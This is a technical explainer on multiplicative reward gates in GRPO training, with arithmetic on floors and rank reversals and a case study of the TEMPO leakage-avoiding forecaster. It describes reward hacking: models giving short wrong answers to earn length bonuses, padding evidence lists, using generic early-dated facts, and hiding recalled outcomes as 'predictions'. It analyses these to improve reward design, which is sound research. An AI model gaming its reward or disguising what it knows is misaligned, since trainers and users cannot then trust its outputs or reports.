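# Multiplicative reward gates in reinforcement learning for language models: design, floors and reward distortion

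## Training a language model on a product of scores

A multiplicative reward gate is a factor, usually between 0 and 1, that scales the score a language model gets for a task (the task reward) during reinforcement learning. The task reward might measure whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, or how close a forecast came to what happened. The gate depends on some other property of the same response, such as its length or whether its reasoning cites any evidence. A response with a task reward of 0.8 and a gate of 0.5 gets a final reward of 0.4. Several gates can be applied at once. For example, *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) multiplies the score of a prediction by separate gates for citation, number of evidence items and length of reasoning.

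Developers add other scores to the task reward because it often misses qualities they care about. For example, a program that compares final answers gives the same mark to a careful derivation and a lucky guess. Developers who also want brevity or honest sourcing have to include those in the reward, but the training algorithm takes only one number per response, so they must combine the scores. Most systems add them. Multiplying is less common and can produce a very different training signal from the same scores.

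### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The product of these token probabilities over a whole response is the probability of that response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Training samples full responses, or completions, from the policy, scores each finished one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the sum over all completions of each one's reward times its probability.

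It may seem odd that this works at all when the score comes from a word count or a unit test, which have no useful slope. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard derivation. The parameters θ affect how probable a completion y is, but they do not appear in its reward R(y). The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the sum of R(y) ∇π(y) over all completions, where π(y) is the probability of y. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), that sum is also an average over completions drawn from the policy:

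∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Policy-gradient methods like this one never differentiate the reward function, so the training algorithm handles a hard gate, which is either 0 or 1, in the same way as a soft gate, which takes values in between. It does matter whether the completions sampled from the policy receive different rewards.

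Raw rewards make poor weights, though. If one completion scores 0.8 and another 0.4, both numbers are positive, and the update pushes towards both. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, so that a completion has to beat some expectation before it becomes more likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the systems in this report, does without one. It samples a group of G completions for the same prompt, often eight, and compares each with the rest. The advantage of completion i is

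Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the group's standard deviation. Every token in the completion gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions penalise drift away from a reference model, but neither device changes the sign of an advantage.

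### Three ways to combine scores

A task reward R can be combined with a secondary score S, also called an auxiliary reward, in several ways. A weighted sum, or additive reward, is R + λS, where the weight λ sets how much the secondary score matters. A product is R × S. A conditional reward includes the auxiliary part only when the task succeeds. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which S is set to zero unless R reaches a threshold t.

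When rewards are summed, a policy can collect S without earning R. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Multi-Reward Hacking* using Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. The task is to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. Trained on correctness alone, the model solves the problem correctly in 205 tokens. When training adds a bonus for answers under 200 tokens, the model replies with only a wrong answer, "1", in 8 tokens. When the bonus depends on a correct answer, the reply is both short and right. A guess always earns the length bonus, whereas an attempt to solve the problem sometimes fails, so the bonus is the more reliable reward. Liu and colleagues found that a model may keep favouring the easier reward even when correctness is given more weight.

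When the scores are multiplied, an answer that gets zero on any factor earns nothing. With task reward R and gates g, d and w, the total is R × g × d × w, and its derivative with respect to g is R × d × w, so the effect of improving one factor depends on the product of the others. Suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If every other factor is 1, the total rises by 0.25. If the task reward is 0.8, another gate is 0.1 and the third is 1, the total rises by only 0.02. The derivative only describes the arithmetic of the reward, and training does not compute it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use this property to justify multiplying by a length factor, because a worthless answer then gains nothing by being short.

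A low gate also mutes differences in task reward. If the gate equals the share of evidence that a completion cites, an excellent forecast and a terrible one both get zero when they cite nothing. For this reason, designers often set a floor, which is a minimum gate value above zero. With a floor of 0.1, a tenth of the difference in task reward remains. Many gates also have a target, the level of the measured property at which the gate reaches 1. Increasing the property beyond the target adds no reward.

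### A group of four

Advantages depend on the whole group, so a numerical example helps show the effect of a gate. Suppose a policy produces four forecasts for one prompt. Two are accurate, with a task reward of 0.8, and two are poor, with a task reward of 0.4. In each pair, one forecast cites all its evidence and has a gate of 1, and the other cites half and has a gate of 0.5. The table gives the advantages under task reward alone and under each way of combining the scores. The sum and the conditional reward use a weight of 1, and the conditional reward counts a task reward of at least 0.6 as success.

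| Completion | Task reward | Gate | Task reward alone | Product | Sum | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, fully cited | 0.8 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.61 | +1.41 | +1.37 |
| Accurate, half cited | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.23 | −0.16 | +0.54 |
| Poor, fully cited | 0.4 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.96 |
| Poor, half cited | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.15 | −1.41 | −0.96 |

On task reward alone, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The gates change the rewards to 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean falls to 0.45, the standard deviation rises to about 0.218, and the advantage of the accurate but half-cited forecast drops from +1 to −0.23. Training now makes this completion less likely, although its forecast is just as good. It also ties with the poor forecast that cites everything, because it has twice the task reward but half the gate value.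 If the accurate forecast's gate were slightly lower, the poor forecast would get the higher total despite its lower task reward, which is an order reversal.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. A designer might believe that an accurate forecast with half its evidence uncited is no better than a poor one with full citations, but more likely nobody considered that trade-off when choosing the numbers. Accurate, fully cited forecasts are still reinforced most strongly, so training moves a policy that often produces them in the intended direction. The danger is greater when such forecasts are rare and most of the policy's accurate forecasts score badly on the gate. Li and colleagues warn of this in their work on length, where too strong a factor can discourage a model from producing its best responses.

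Sums have the same problem. At a citation weight of 1, the sum discourages the accurate, half-cited forecast and encourages the poor, fully cited one, which is worse than the tie under the product. Zhang and Stadie show that each score's contribution to the advantage is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation within the group. Here the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the citation score 0.25, so at equal weights the citation score contributes more. The contributions are equal at a citation weight of 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8. At a weight of 0.2, the four advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21, with both accurate forecasts positive. But the standard deviations differ from prompt to prompt and shift during training, so a weight that is safe for one group may not be for the next. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *GDEPO* that a summed reward can also give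 a correct proof a negative advantage in automated theorem proving, and that leading provers avoid this by training on correctness alone.

The conditional reward does better on this group. The accurate, half-cited forecast keeps a positive advantage at any positive weight, and in general no failed completion can score higher than a successful one. A successful completion can still score below the group mean if most of the group also succeeds and scores higher on the secondary property. When the task reward is graded, as it is for forecasts, someone has to set a threshold for success, and a forecast just under it loses the whole bonus.

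### What cancels

If all four forecasts instead have a gate of 0.5, the rewards become 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. Any positive factor shared by the whole group scales the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A low gate therefore lowers a completion's advantage only if others in its group have higher gates. If every completion from a policy cites half its evidence, training gives the policy no incentive to cite more. Its average reward is half what it could be, but the update is the same as it would be without a gate.

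Liu and colleagues show the same cancellation with two completions. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, even though 2 means success on both objectives and 1 means success on only one. Their advantages are ±0.7071 instead of the ±1 given by the formula above, because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. This choice multiplies every advantage in a group of a given size by the same factor and never changes a sign.

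The cancellation depends on dividing by σ, which some variants, including Dr. GRPO and the version in DeepSeek-V3.2, do not do. In those variants, the ungated group of four would have advantages of ±0.2, and a common gate of 0.5 would reduce them to ±0.1. The gate would still give the policy no incentive to cite more, but it would reduce that prompt's influence on the update.

### Groups with identical rewards

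If all completions in a group get the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong, every deviation from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation σ. The advantage is then 0/0. Shen and colleagues explain that implementations either add a small constant to σ or skip the group, and that the group contributes nothing to the gradient in either case.

With a task reward that is either 0 or 1, the chance of this is easy to work out. If each completion succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group has identical rewards with probability

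(1 − p)^G + p^G

as Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, set out. For groups of eight this is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 85% at p = 0.02. It passes one half once p drops below about 0.083. Larger groups help, but slowly: with 32 completions the corresponding threshold is about 0.021.

These figures hold for a single prompt, and putting a model's average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of groups with identical rewards. If half the prompts have p = 0.02 and the other half p = 0.98, the average is 0.5, yet 85% of groups have identical rewards. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with groups of eight and found that between 28% and 45% of groups carried no signal. They had picked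 problems of medium difficulty, where such groups should be least common. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model the share was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all correct.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward can make learning slow if it varies little among a model's outputs, and that the same reward can vary a lot for one language model and hardly at all for another. That result concerns policy gradients in general, but GRPO divides by σ, which magnifies small differences when rewards are nearly tied. The squared advantages in a group therefore add up to roughly G however narrow the spread, provided that σ is well above the small constant.

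This lets small differences in a soft gate have a large effect when every answer in a group is right. If four correct answers have gates of 1, 0.99, 1 and 0.99, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, as large as if two of the answers had been wrong. Without the gate, the group would have no effect on the policy. When every answer is wrong and scores 0, the gates make no difference because each product is still 0. A weighted sum would instead rank the wrong answers by their secondary scores alone and push the policy towards the best of them at full strength.

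## TEMPO: gates for citation, number of evidence items and reasoning length

TEMPO uses three gates together to train a language model to forecast past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. Researchers often test forecasters on past events, which is called backtesting, because they can check the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a test on future events can take months or years. But a language model may have read about a past outcome during its original training, and may recall it instead of predicting it. Researchers call it leakage when a forecast uses information from after the question's cutoff date.

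One of TEMPO's test questions asks for the annual value of basketball player Patty Mills's next contract, using only what was public before 2 August 2021. Eight days later, Mills signed with the Brooklyn Nets for about $6.04 million a year. A model without TEMPO's training, but with the cutoff stated in its prompt, predicted $11 million. It listed as evidence that Mills had been a key player for the Nets in the season just finished, although he had spent that season with San Antonio.

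Search results can leak later information even with a date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a filtered search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, a topic relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) gave three models date-filtered search on questions whose answers came out after the models' training data ended. Claims from after the cutoff still carried 17% to 19% of the weight in the models' reasoning, compared with under 1% without search. Their remedy, TimeSPEC, extracts the claims from a draft forecast, checks when each became public, and has the model write a new forecast from the verified claims alone. This takes several model calls and about ten searches per question. TEMPO instead tries to train the model not to use information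 from after the cutoff, so that one call is enough.

### Counting leaked claims

The model first thinks in free text and then writes a structured answer. In the answer, it lists its evidence with the date each fact first became public, writes a paragraph of reasoning that cites the items by number, and then gives a prediction. The prompt includes instructions to cite every item and to introduce no new facts in the reasoning.

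Each of the three tasks has a task reward between 0 and 1. In the stock task, the model ranks five companies by their return over a later period. The reward is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation with the true order and ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. In the salary task, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, or 0 if the error exceeds 100%. In the legal task, the model gives a probability p that the petitioner, the party asking a court to overturn a decision, will win. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the petitioner won and 0 otherwise.

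A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, checks whether the dates are plausible and replaces any that are too early with realistic ones. For example, a company cannot publish its full-year results before the year ends. An item dated after the cutoff counts as a leaked claim, while an undated item counts as clean. The count covers only the evidence list, so it misses knowledge from after the cutoff that shapes the prediction without appearing in the list.

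After TEMPO training, the answer to the Mills question listed ten facts, cited all ten and predicted $6 million. The checker flagged one fact, that Mills was 33, because his birthday fell nine days after the cutoff. It passed the claim that he averaged 8.3 points a game that season, although the real figure was 10.8. The checker tests only dates, and a false fact counts towards coverage as much as a true one.

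### One group, two modes

TEMPO samples 12 completions per prompt. If any of them contains a leaked claim, the whole group goes into leakage mode, and a completion with n leaked claims earns

exp(−0.5n)

This gives 1 for a clean completion, 0.61 for one leaked claim, 0.37 for two and 0.007 for ten. Early in training, when most completions leak several times, a clean-or-leaked score would often be the same for the whole group, while the exponential still gives higher scores to completions that leak less.

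If all 12 are clean, the group goes into performance mode, and each completion earns

task reward × coverage gate × evidence gate × reasoning gate

A single leak therefore removes the task reward for every completion in the group. Suppose eleven completions are clean and the twelfth has one leaked claim. Ignoring small bonuses, the usual GRPO formula gives the leaked completion an advantage of −3.32 and each clean one +0.30, regardless of forecast quality. TEMPO adds a term that compares each reward with the average for the batch of eight prompts, but the clean completions in the group still tie.

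Zhang and Stadie separate the modes because the score that varies more dominates a weighted sum, and because leaked answers are often more accurate, so the two scores often conflict. These are good reasons to avoid a sum, but they don't rule out a hard gate on each completion. If one of the 12 completions leaked, the gate would give it zero and still compare the other eleven on accuracy. If all 12 leaked, the gate would give no signal, so it would need something like the exponential as a fallback.

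The switch is strict because a group is clean only if none of its 12 completions leaks. If each completion leaks independently with probability q, the chance of a clean group is (1 − q)^12, which is 54% at q = 0.05 and 28% at q = 0.1. The final experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (the 30B and 35B models below). On salaries, the 35B model's share of groups in performance mode started at zero, passed one half at step 25 of 211 and ended at 81%. The 30B model's share rose from 50% to 99% on the same task. The starting figures probably come from a single batch of eight prompts, since they are all multiples of one eighth, but the share clearly rose, and the gates came to govern most of the training.

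### The three gates

| Gate | Formula | Reaches 1 at | Median before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | max(coverage, 0.20) | every item cited | not used to set the gate |
| Evidence | min(items / 8, 1) | 8 distinct items | 7 to 9 items |
| Reasoning | min(words / 120, 1) | 120 words | 150 to 170 words |

Coverage is the number of items cited in the reasoning divided by the number listed. The word count covers only the reasoning paragraph, not the free text before it. For example, a forecast with a task reward of 0.8 might list six items, cite three of them and contain 90 words of reasoning. Its gates for coverage, number of items and reasoning length are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.28, so its final reward is 0.225. Only the coverage gate has a floor, which lets a forecast that cites nothing keep a fifth of its reward.

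The evidence and reasoning targets come from the base models' output. Zhang and Stadie wanted to penalise a decline from that starting point without demanding more than the models already did. The reasoning target fits this aim because it is well below the usual length, but the evidence target can exceed the usual number of items. Where the median is 7 items, a typical untrained completion has an evidence gate of 0.875, so the model can gain reward by padding its list from the first training step.

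The form of the coverage gate is less clear. The hyperparameter table lists a "coverage target" of 0.80 beside the floor of 0.20, but the published formula has no target, and its value rises until every item is cited. If the gate reached 1 at 80% coverage, citing the last fifth of the items would have added no reward. The target may be left over from an earlier version, because the same table lists a schedule for the leakage weight, falling from 0.95 to 0.80, that belonged to the first version of the reward and does not appear in the final algorithm. Coverage on salaries rose from 80% to 92% for the 35B model, which is consistent with a gate without a target, but the model was also prompted to cite every item, so this result is inconclusive.

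In leakage mode, the first two gates survive as small bonuses for clean completions:

0.05 × coverage gate + 0.02 × evidence gate

The bonuses add at most 0.07, while a single leaked claim lowers the reward by 0.39, so they cannot lift a leaked completion above a clean one. But they determine how clean completions rank against each other, so in the group with eleven clean forecasts, a completion gains from citing more evidence but not from forecasting better. Zhang and Stadie left out the reasoning gate here because writing less can be a legitimate way to avoid leaks.

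### Four versions of the reward

TEMPO's final reward design is its fourth. The first was a weighted sum of the leakage and task scores that put most of the weight on leakage and ignored coverage. Within 50 steps, coverage fell from 88% to 53%. The model had learned to write vague, safe-sounding evidence with early dates and to offer few items that it could cite. The share of malformed answers rose from 2% to over 90% by step 200, because the penalty for them was too weak to offset the reward for leaking less.

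The second version introduced the two modes, the coverage gate and the coverage bonus. Coverage held up, but a salary run on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63. The penalty for malformed answers now had no limit, and negative advantages outweighed positive ones by 11:1 to 99:1. A long, sensible answer with a formatting error at the end also received the same penalty as complete nonsense. Zhang and Stadie also blamed extra weights within each mode, which weakened the useful signal.

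The third version removed those weights, capped the penalty at five times the largest positive advantage and softened it for long near-misses. It also lowered the sampling temperature and allowed larger updates. Zhang and Stadie wanted every malformed answer to rank below the worst readable one, but the cap can reverse that order. Suppose a group in leakage mode has ten clean completions, one with a leaked claim and one malformed. Ignoring the bonuses and the batch term, the clean completions have advantages of +0.32 and the leaked one −3.16. The cap then gives the malformed answer −1.58, so training discourages it only half as strongly as the readable answer with the leak.

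Training no longer broke down, but the 35B model's answers got shorter. Evidence lists fell from 7–9 items to 3–5, and reasoning fell from more than 150 words to 60–80. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a task reward that measured only accuracy. The coverage gate may also have contributed, because a short list is easier to cite in full.

The fourth version added the evidence gate, the reasoning gate and the evidence bonus in leakage mode. A shrunken completion with 4 items and 70 words would keep 29% of its reward. In all six final runs, the number of evidence items and the reasoning length stayed within one standard deviation of the base model's distribution.

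The fourth version also added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on drift from the original model, so the improvement may not be due to the gates alone. The penalty lowers the advantage of tokens whose probability has grown more than average relative to that model, excluding formatting tokens. This penalty could keep the lists and the reasoning near their original length even without gates. Separating the two effects would require one run with the gates but no KL penalty and another with the penalty but no gates. The appendices report costs, validation scores, controls and case studies, but no such ablation. Comparing the earlier versions doesn't isolate the gates' effect either, because each version changed several things at once and the reported failures came from different models. The best evidence for the gates is that they act directly on what went wrong, but how much of the improvement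 they caused is unknown.

### Results

The table compares each model before and after TEMPO training, using the same prompt. Leakage is the average share of leaked items, and the task score is the ungated task reward. The control column gives the model's score before TEMPO training on other questions, whose answers appeared after February 2026, too late to be in its training data.

| Model and task | Leakage | Task score | Control score | Coverage |
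|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, stocks | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.476 | 94.6% → 99.3% |
| 30B, salaries | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 0.454 | 83.0% → 91.2% |
| 30B, legal | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 0.707 | 61.7% → 75.7% |
| 35B, stocks | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 0.497 | 88.4% → 95.7% |
| 35B, salaries | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 0.549 | 80.0% → 92.0% |
| 35B, legal | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 0.647 | 69.0% → 74.1% |

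Leakage fell and coverage rose in all six cases, and the task score rose in five. The exception was the 35B model on stocks, where the untrained model had the highest leakage of all and some of its accuracy probably came from later share prices.

On the legal questions, a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.75, because the squared error would always be 0.25. Training improved the 35B model's forecasts, but its score of 0.741 is still slightly below that baseline. The 30B model scores higher, at 0.804.

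The coverage gate also had the least success on the legal task. On validation questions, the 35B model's coverage fell from 70.3% to 66.4% over training, its leakage rose from 2.3% to 2.8%, and its task score fell from 0.765 to 0.746. Coverage on the test questions rose, as the table shows, but those results may come from a different version of the model. The validation figures describe the end of training, whereas the test results come from the saved version that best combined low leakage with readable output. The legal runs were also shorter, at 69 to 100 steps compared with more than 200 for the other tasks. Zhang and Stadie suggest that legal arguments are harder to break into items that can be cited. Coverage of 66% cuts the reward by a third, but that penalty was not enough to make this model cite more.

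Zhang and Stadie also prove that, under assumptions about how smoothly the policy responds to training, leakage falls to near zero and performance then improves. In the proof, "performance" means the task reward after gating, which can rise through better citation alone. The validation scores suggest that this happened in some runs. Coverage rose in five of the six runs, but the task score changed by less than 0.02 in all four stock and legal runs. The task score rose clearly only on salaries, from 0.634 to 0.687 for the 30B model and from 0.536 to 0.686 for the 35B model.

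TimeSPEC, the baseline in TEMPO's experiments, leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six cases. TEMPO scored higher on the task for stocks with both models and for salaries with the 30B model, while TimeSPEC scored higher in the other three cases. TEMPO's coverage was higher in all six cases, at 74% to 99% compared with 65% to 76% for TimeSPEC, but only TEMPO was trained for coverage. TEMPO's more practical advantage is that it needs no searches and only one model call.

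Date-filtered search without TimeSPEC's checks did much better than either on salaries and legal cases. With the 35B model, it scored 0.778 on salaries with a leakage rate of 3.7%, while TEMPO scored 0.631. Zhang and Stadie attribute such gaps to contamination. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but search also supplies legitimate evidence that the model lacks, and Zhang and colleagues found that search adds real predictive value.

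### Knowledge that stays off the list

Low leakage in the evidence list does not prove that a forecast is honest. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models multiple-choice questions about dated economic facts, such as US inflation in June 2023. Each option paired a value with a statement that the model either already knew the outcome or was predicting it. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as of a date before the outcome, its claims to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It still gave the answers it had learned but labelled them predictions. The experiment used instructions, not training, so it does not show that TEMPO has the same effect. But TEMPO's leakage reward also acts only on what the model writes, so a model could satisfy it by leaving leaked facts out of the list.

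Even partial recall of an outcome can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. If memory moves a probability halfway from an honest estimate to the true outcome, the squared error falls by three quarters. Zhang and Stadie, who also wrote the TEMPO paper, make this calculation in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). They also examine the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after the end of its training data. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after that point, which the models could not have memorised. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, as a leaking model would, because models have more information about the period near the end of their training data. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this effect from skill or leakage.

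The same problem affects TEMPO's control. TEMPO treats the trained models' 14% to 45% lead over the control scores as evidence of genuine prediction, but the untrained models, which leak more, also beat the control scores in all six cases. The test and control questions also differ. The salary test has 137 basketball contracts, while its control has 26 from baseball, hockey and American football. A gap between test and control scores could reflect easier questions, better knowledge of the period or hidden recall.

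Zhang and Stadie's audit found no significant leakage effect in the 35B model, using GPT-5 as a comparison. However, it covered prediction-market questions from 2025 and 2026, while TEMPO's test events date from 2014 to 2024. Across the models in that comparison, the smallest effects the method could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098, about the size of many of the gains in the table. The audit would also have missed leakage that was equally strong before and after its dividing date. Testing the TEMPO-trained models on the questions from after February 2026 would be more direct, but the control experiments tested only the models without TEMPO training.

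## What TEMPO's floor and targets do to the training signal

Zhang and Stadie give a short reason for each of TEMPO's gates but do not work out which completions the formulas favour, though most of this can be done with arithmetic. Let n be the number of evidence items a completion lists and k the number its reasoning cites. In performance mode, the coverage gate is max(k/n, 0.2) and the evidence gate is min(n/8, 1).

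### The flat region under the floor

A completion that lists eight items has a coverage of 0 if it cites none and 0.125 if it cites one. The floor raises the gate to 0.20 in both cases, so the first citation does not change the gate. The second brings coverage to 0.25 and raises the gate by 0.05, and each later citation adds 0.125. Longer lists need more citations before the gate rises. The first two have no effect with 10 items, and the first three have no effect with 15.

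TEMPO's floor preserves the training signal for accuracy but removes it for a first citation, although Zhang and Stadie write that it preserves "gradient signal for improving citation alongside accuracy". Better forecasts still earn more even if no completion in the group cites anything. But a completion that cites one item in eight earns the same reward as an equally accurate one that cites none. Without the floor, it would earn more, and training would reinforce the citation. With the floor, a model that had stopped citing would have to produce two citations in the same answer by chance before citing raised its reward.

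A gate of 0.2 + 0.8 × coverage would keep both signals. It has the same minimum and also reaches 1 at full coverage, but every citation raises it. If full coverage takes eight citations, each one adds 0.1. The drawback is that partial coverage is penalized less. A completion that cites half its evidence would keep 60% of its reward instead of 50%.

The flat region probably had little effect on the published runs. Average coverage was far above 20% in every reported result, even during the collapse under the first version of the reward. Some individual completions may have fallen below 20%, but the floor mainly guards against a failure that these models were not close to.

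### How much the size of the floor matters

Zhang and Stadie do not explain why they chose 0.20. Almost any positive number would work in a group where no completion cites anything, because dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO cancels any factor shared by the whole group.

The size does matter in a mixed group. Suppose four completions each list eight items and write enough words to fill the reasoning gate. Two are accurate, with a task reward of 0.8, and two are poor, with 0.4. In each pair, one cites everything and the other cites nothing. These are the advantages under four possible floors:

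| Completion | No floor | Floor 0.2 | Floor 0.5 | Floor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, all cited | +1.51 | +1.57 | +1.61 | +1.36 |
| Accurate, none cited | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.23 | +0.52 |
| Poor, all cited | +0.30 | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| Poor, none cited | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

Without a floor, the two uncited forecasts score the same, although one is twice as good. TEMPO's floor separates them slightly, but training still encourages the poor forecast with citations and discourages the accurate one without them. These two score the same at a floor of 0.5, and above that the accurate one scores higher. But a high floor also weakens the incentive to cite. The gap between the accurate forecasts with and without citations shrinks from 2.41 with no floor to 0.84 with a floor of 0.8.

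TEMPO's advantage also has a batch-level term, λ × (reward − batch mean), which is not divided by the standard deviation. The floor's size therefore affects this term even when no completion in the group cites anything. For task rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the term separates the two completions by 0.4λ when both cite everything and by only 0.08λ when both are at the floor. How much the term contributes is unclear, because Zhang and Stadie give no value for λ.

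The batch term also lowers the advantage of every completion in an uncited group if other groups in the batch have higher rewards. On average, this does not push the policy to cite. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own completions is zero, and subtracting the same amount from the advantage of every completion for a prompt mostly adds noise without changing the expected update.

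### When a worse forecast earns more

Gates can reverse the order of two forecasts when their gate values differ by a larger ratio than their task rewards. A gate with a floor c ranges from c to 1, so it can reverse the order if the task rewards differ by a ratio below 1/c, but not above it. TEMPO's coverage gate has a floor of 0.2, so its limit is five to one. With the other gates at 1, a forecast that scores 0.95 and cites nothing earns 0.19, less than a fully cited forecast that scores 0.20.

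The evidence and reasoning gates have no floor, so they have no such limit. An empty evidence list reduces the whole reward to zero, whatever the coverage floor. Reversals also occur among ordinary answers. With full citation and at least 120 words of reasoning, a forecast that scores 0.9 with four evidence items earns 0.45, while one that scores 0.6 with eight earns 0.60.

Going from seven cited items to eight raises the reward by a seventh, or 14%, as much as raising the task score from 0.70 to 0.80. That score increase would require cutting the error from 30% to 20% on the salary task, or raising the probability given to the actual winner from about 45% to 55% on the legal task. The largest proportional rise in test score from TEMPO training was 13%, for the 35B model on salaries, so citing one more short fact can raise the reward more than a full training run's improvement in forecasting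 does.

Adding floors to the other gates would help, but the floors would multiply too. If all three gates had a floor of 0.2, the lowest combined gate would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, and a completion could still lose to one with little more than 1/125 of its task score. To keep the combined minimum at 0.2, each gate would need a floor of about 0.58. Smaller shortfalls also compound. In TEMPO as published, a completion with four items, no citations and 60 words of reasoning has a combined gate of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05, so it loses to a complete answer with little more than a twentieth of its task score.

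Because reversals depend on ratios, the task reward's zero point matters. Under plain GRPO, adding 0.5 to every task reward changes nothing, because the group mean rises by the same amount. Under a product, the same addition brings the ratios closer to 1 and gives the gates more influence. The effect is large in the legal task, where a 50% forecast always scores 0.75 and a perfect one scores 1, so every forecast that favours the right side falls within that narrow range. A perfect forecast with six cited items earns 0.75, the same as a 50% forecast with eight.

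Rescaling the legal score so that a coin flip earned zero would prevent this, but forecasts on the wrong side would then have negative scores. Multiplying a negative score by a low gate brings it closer to zero, so citing less would raise the reward for a bad forecast. To avoid that, the designer would have to cut scores off at zero, and then a slightly wrong forecast and a badly wrong one would get the same score.

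When differences within a group are small, each factor affects the advantages roughly in proportion to its percentage spread. If task scores vary by 5% around their mean and item counts by 15%, the item count dominates the ranking. Unlike a weighted sum, TEMPO's product has no weight that the designer can turn down, but raising a gate to a power below 1 would similarly reduce its influence. Taking the square root, for example, would roughly halve it.

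A model's behavior does not always match these incentives. The legal task has the narrowest range of useful task scores, so the gates should have a large effect there, but it was the only task where coverage fell during a validation run. Accuracy and the gates also do not conflict in every group. A forecast that is the most accurate in its group and fully satisfies every gate always ranks first, so reversals matter most while a model rarely produces such forecasts.

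### A count of citations, capped at eight

The coverage and evidence gates simplify when multiplied. With eight items or fewer, the product is k/n × n/8, and the n cancels to leave k/8. With more than eight, the evidence gate is 1 and the product is k/n. Both cases fit one formula:

coverage gate × evidence gate = k / max(n, 8)

This holds as long as coverage is at least 20% and no item appears twice in the same words.

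For lists of up to eight items, the score depends only on how many items the completion cites. A completion that lists four items and cites them all gets 0.5, as does one that lists eight and cites four. Zhang and Stadie introduced the coverage gate to penalise evidence that the reasoning never uses, but the evidence gate exactly offsets that penalty on these short lists. Unused items lower the score only from the ninth item onwards.

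This may partly explain the fall in coverage on the legal task. An answer that cites five of seven items has 71% coverage. Adding an uncited eighth item lowers coverage to 63% but leaves the reward unchanged. Zhang and Stadie report the percentage of items cited but not the number, so their figures cannot confirm this explanation.

In leakage mode, the two gates enter the reward as separate bonuses and do not cancel, so adding an uncited item can lower the reward. If a clean completion lists four items and cites all of them, adding a fifth without citing it lowers the coverage bonus by 0.01 and raises the evidence bonus by only 0.0025. Once the group reaches performance mode, adding the same uncited item does not lower the reward.

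The easiest way to fully satisfy all three gates is to write eight short facts and cite each once in a 120-word paragraph, which allows 15 words per fact. Coverage depends only on whether an item's bracketed number appears somewhere in the paragraph, so a single sentence ending in eight bracketed numbers would get full coverage.

The facts also have to pass the date check, and a longer list is more likely to contain one that fails. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, a group of 12 completions with four items each has no flagged items 62% of the time. With eight items each, that falls to 38%. A model can avoid this trade-off by filling its list with old or generic facts that no checker would date after the cutoff. Together, the count and the date check favour short, safe, interchangeable items.

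The task reward counteracts this only if better evidence leads to better predictions. It might, because the model writes the prediction after the evidence. But the model also reasons in free text before it writes the list, so it can choose a prediction first, then find eight facts to support it, and receive the same reward as if it had based the prediction on the evidence.

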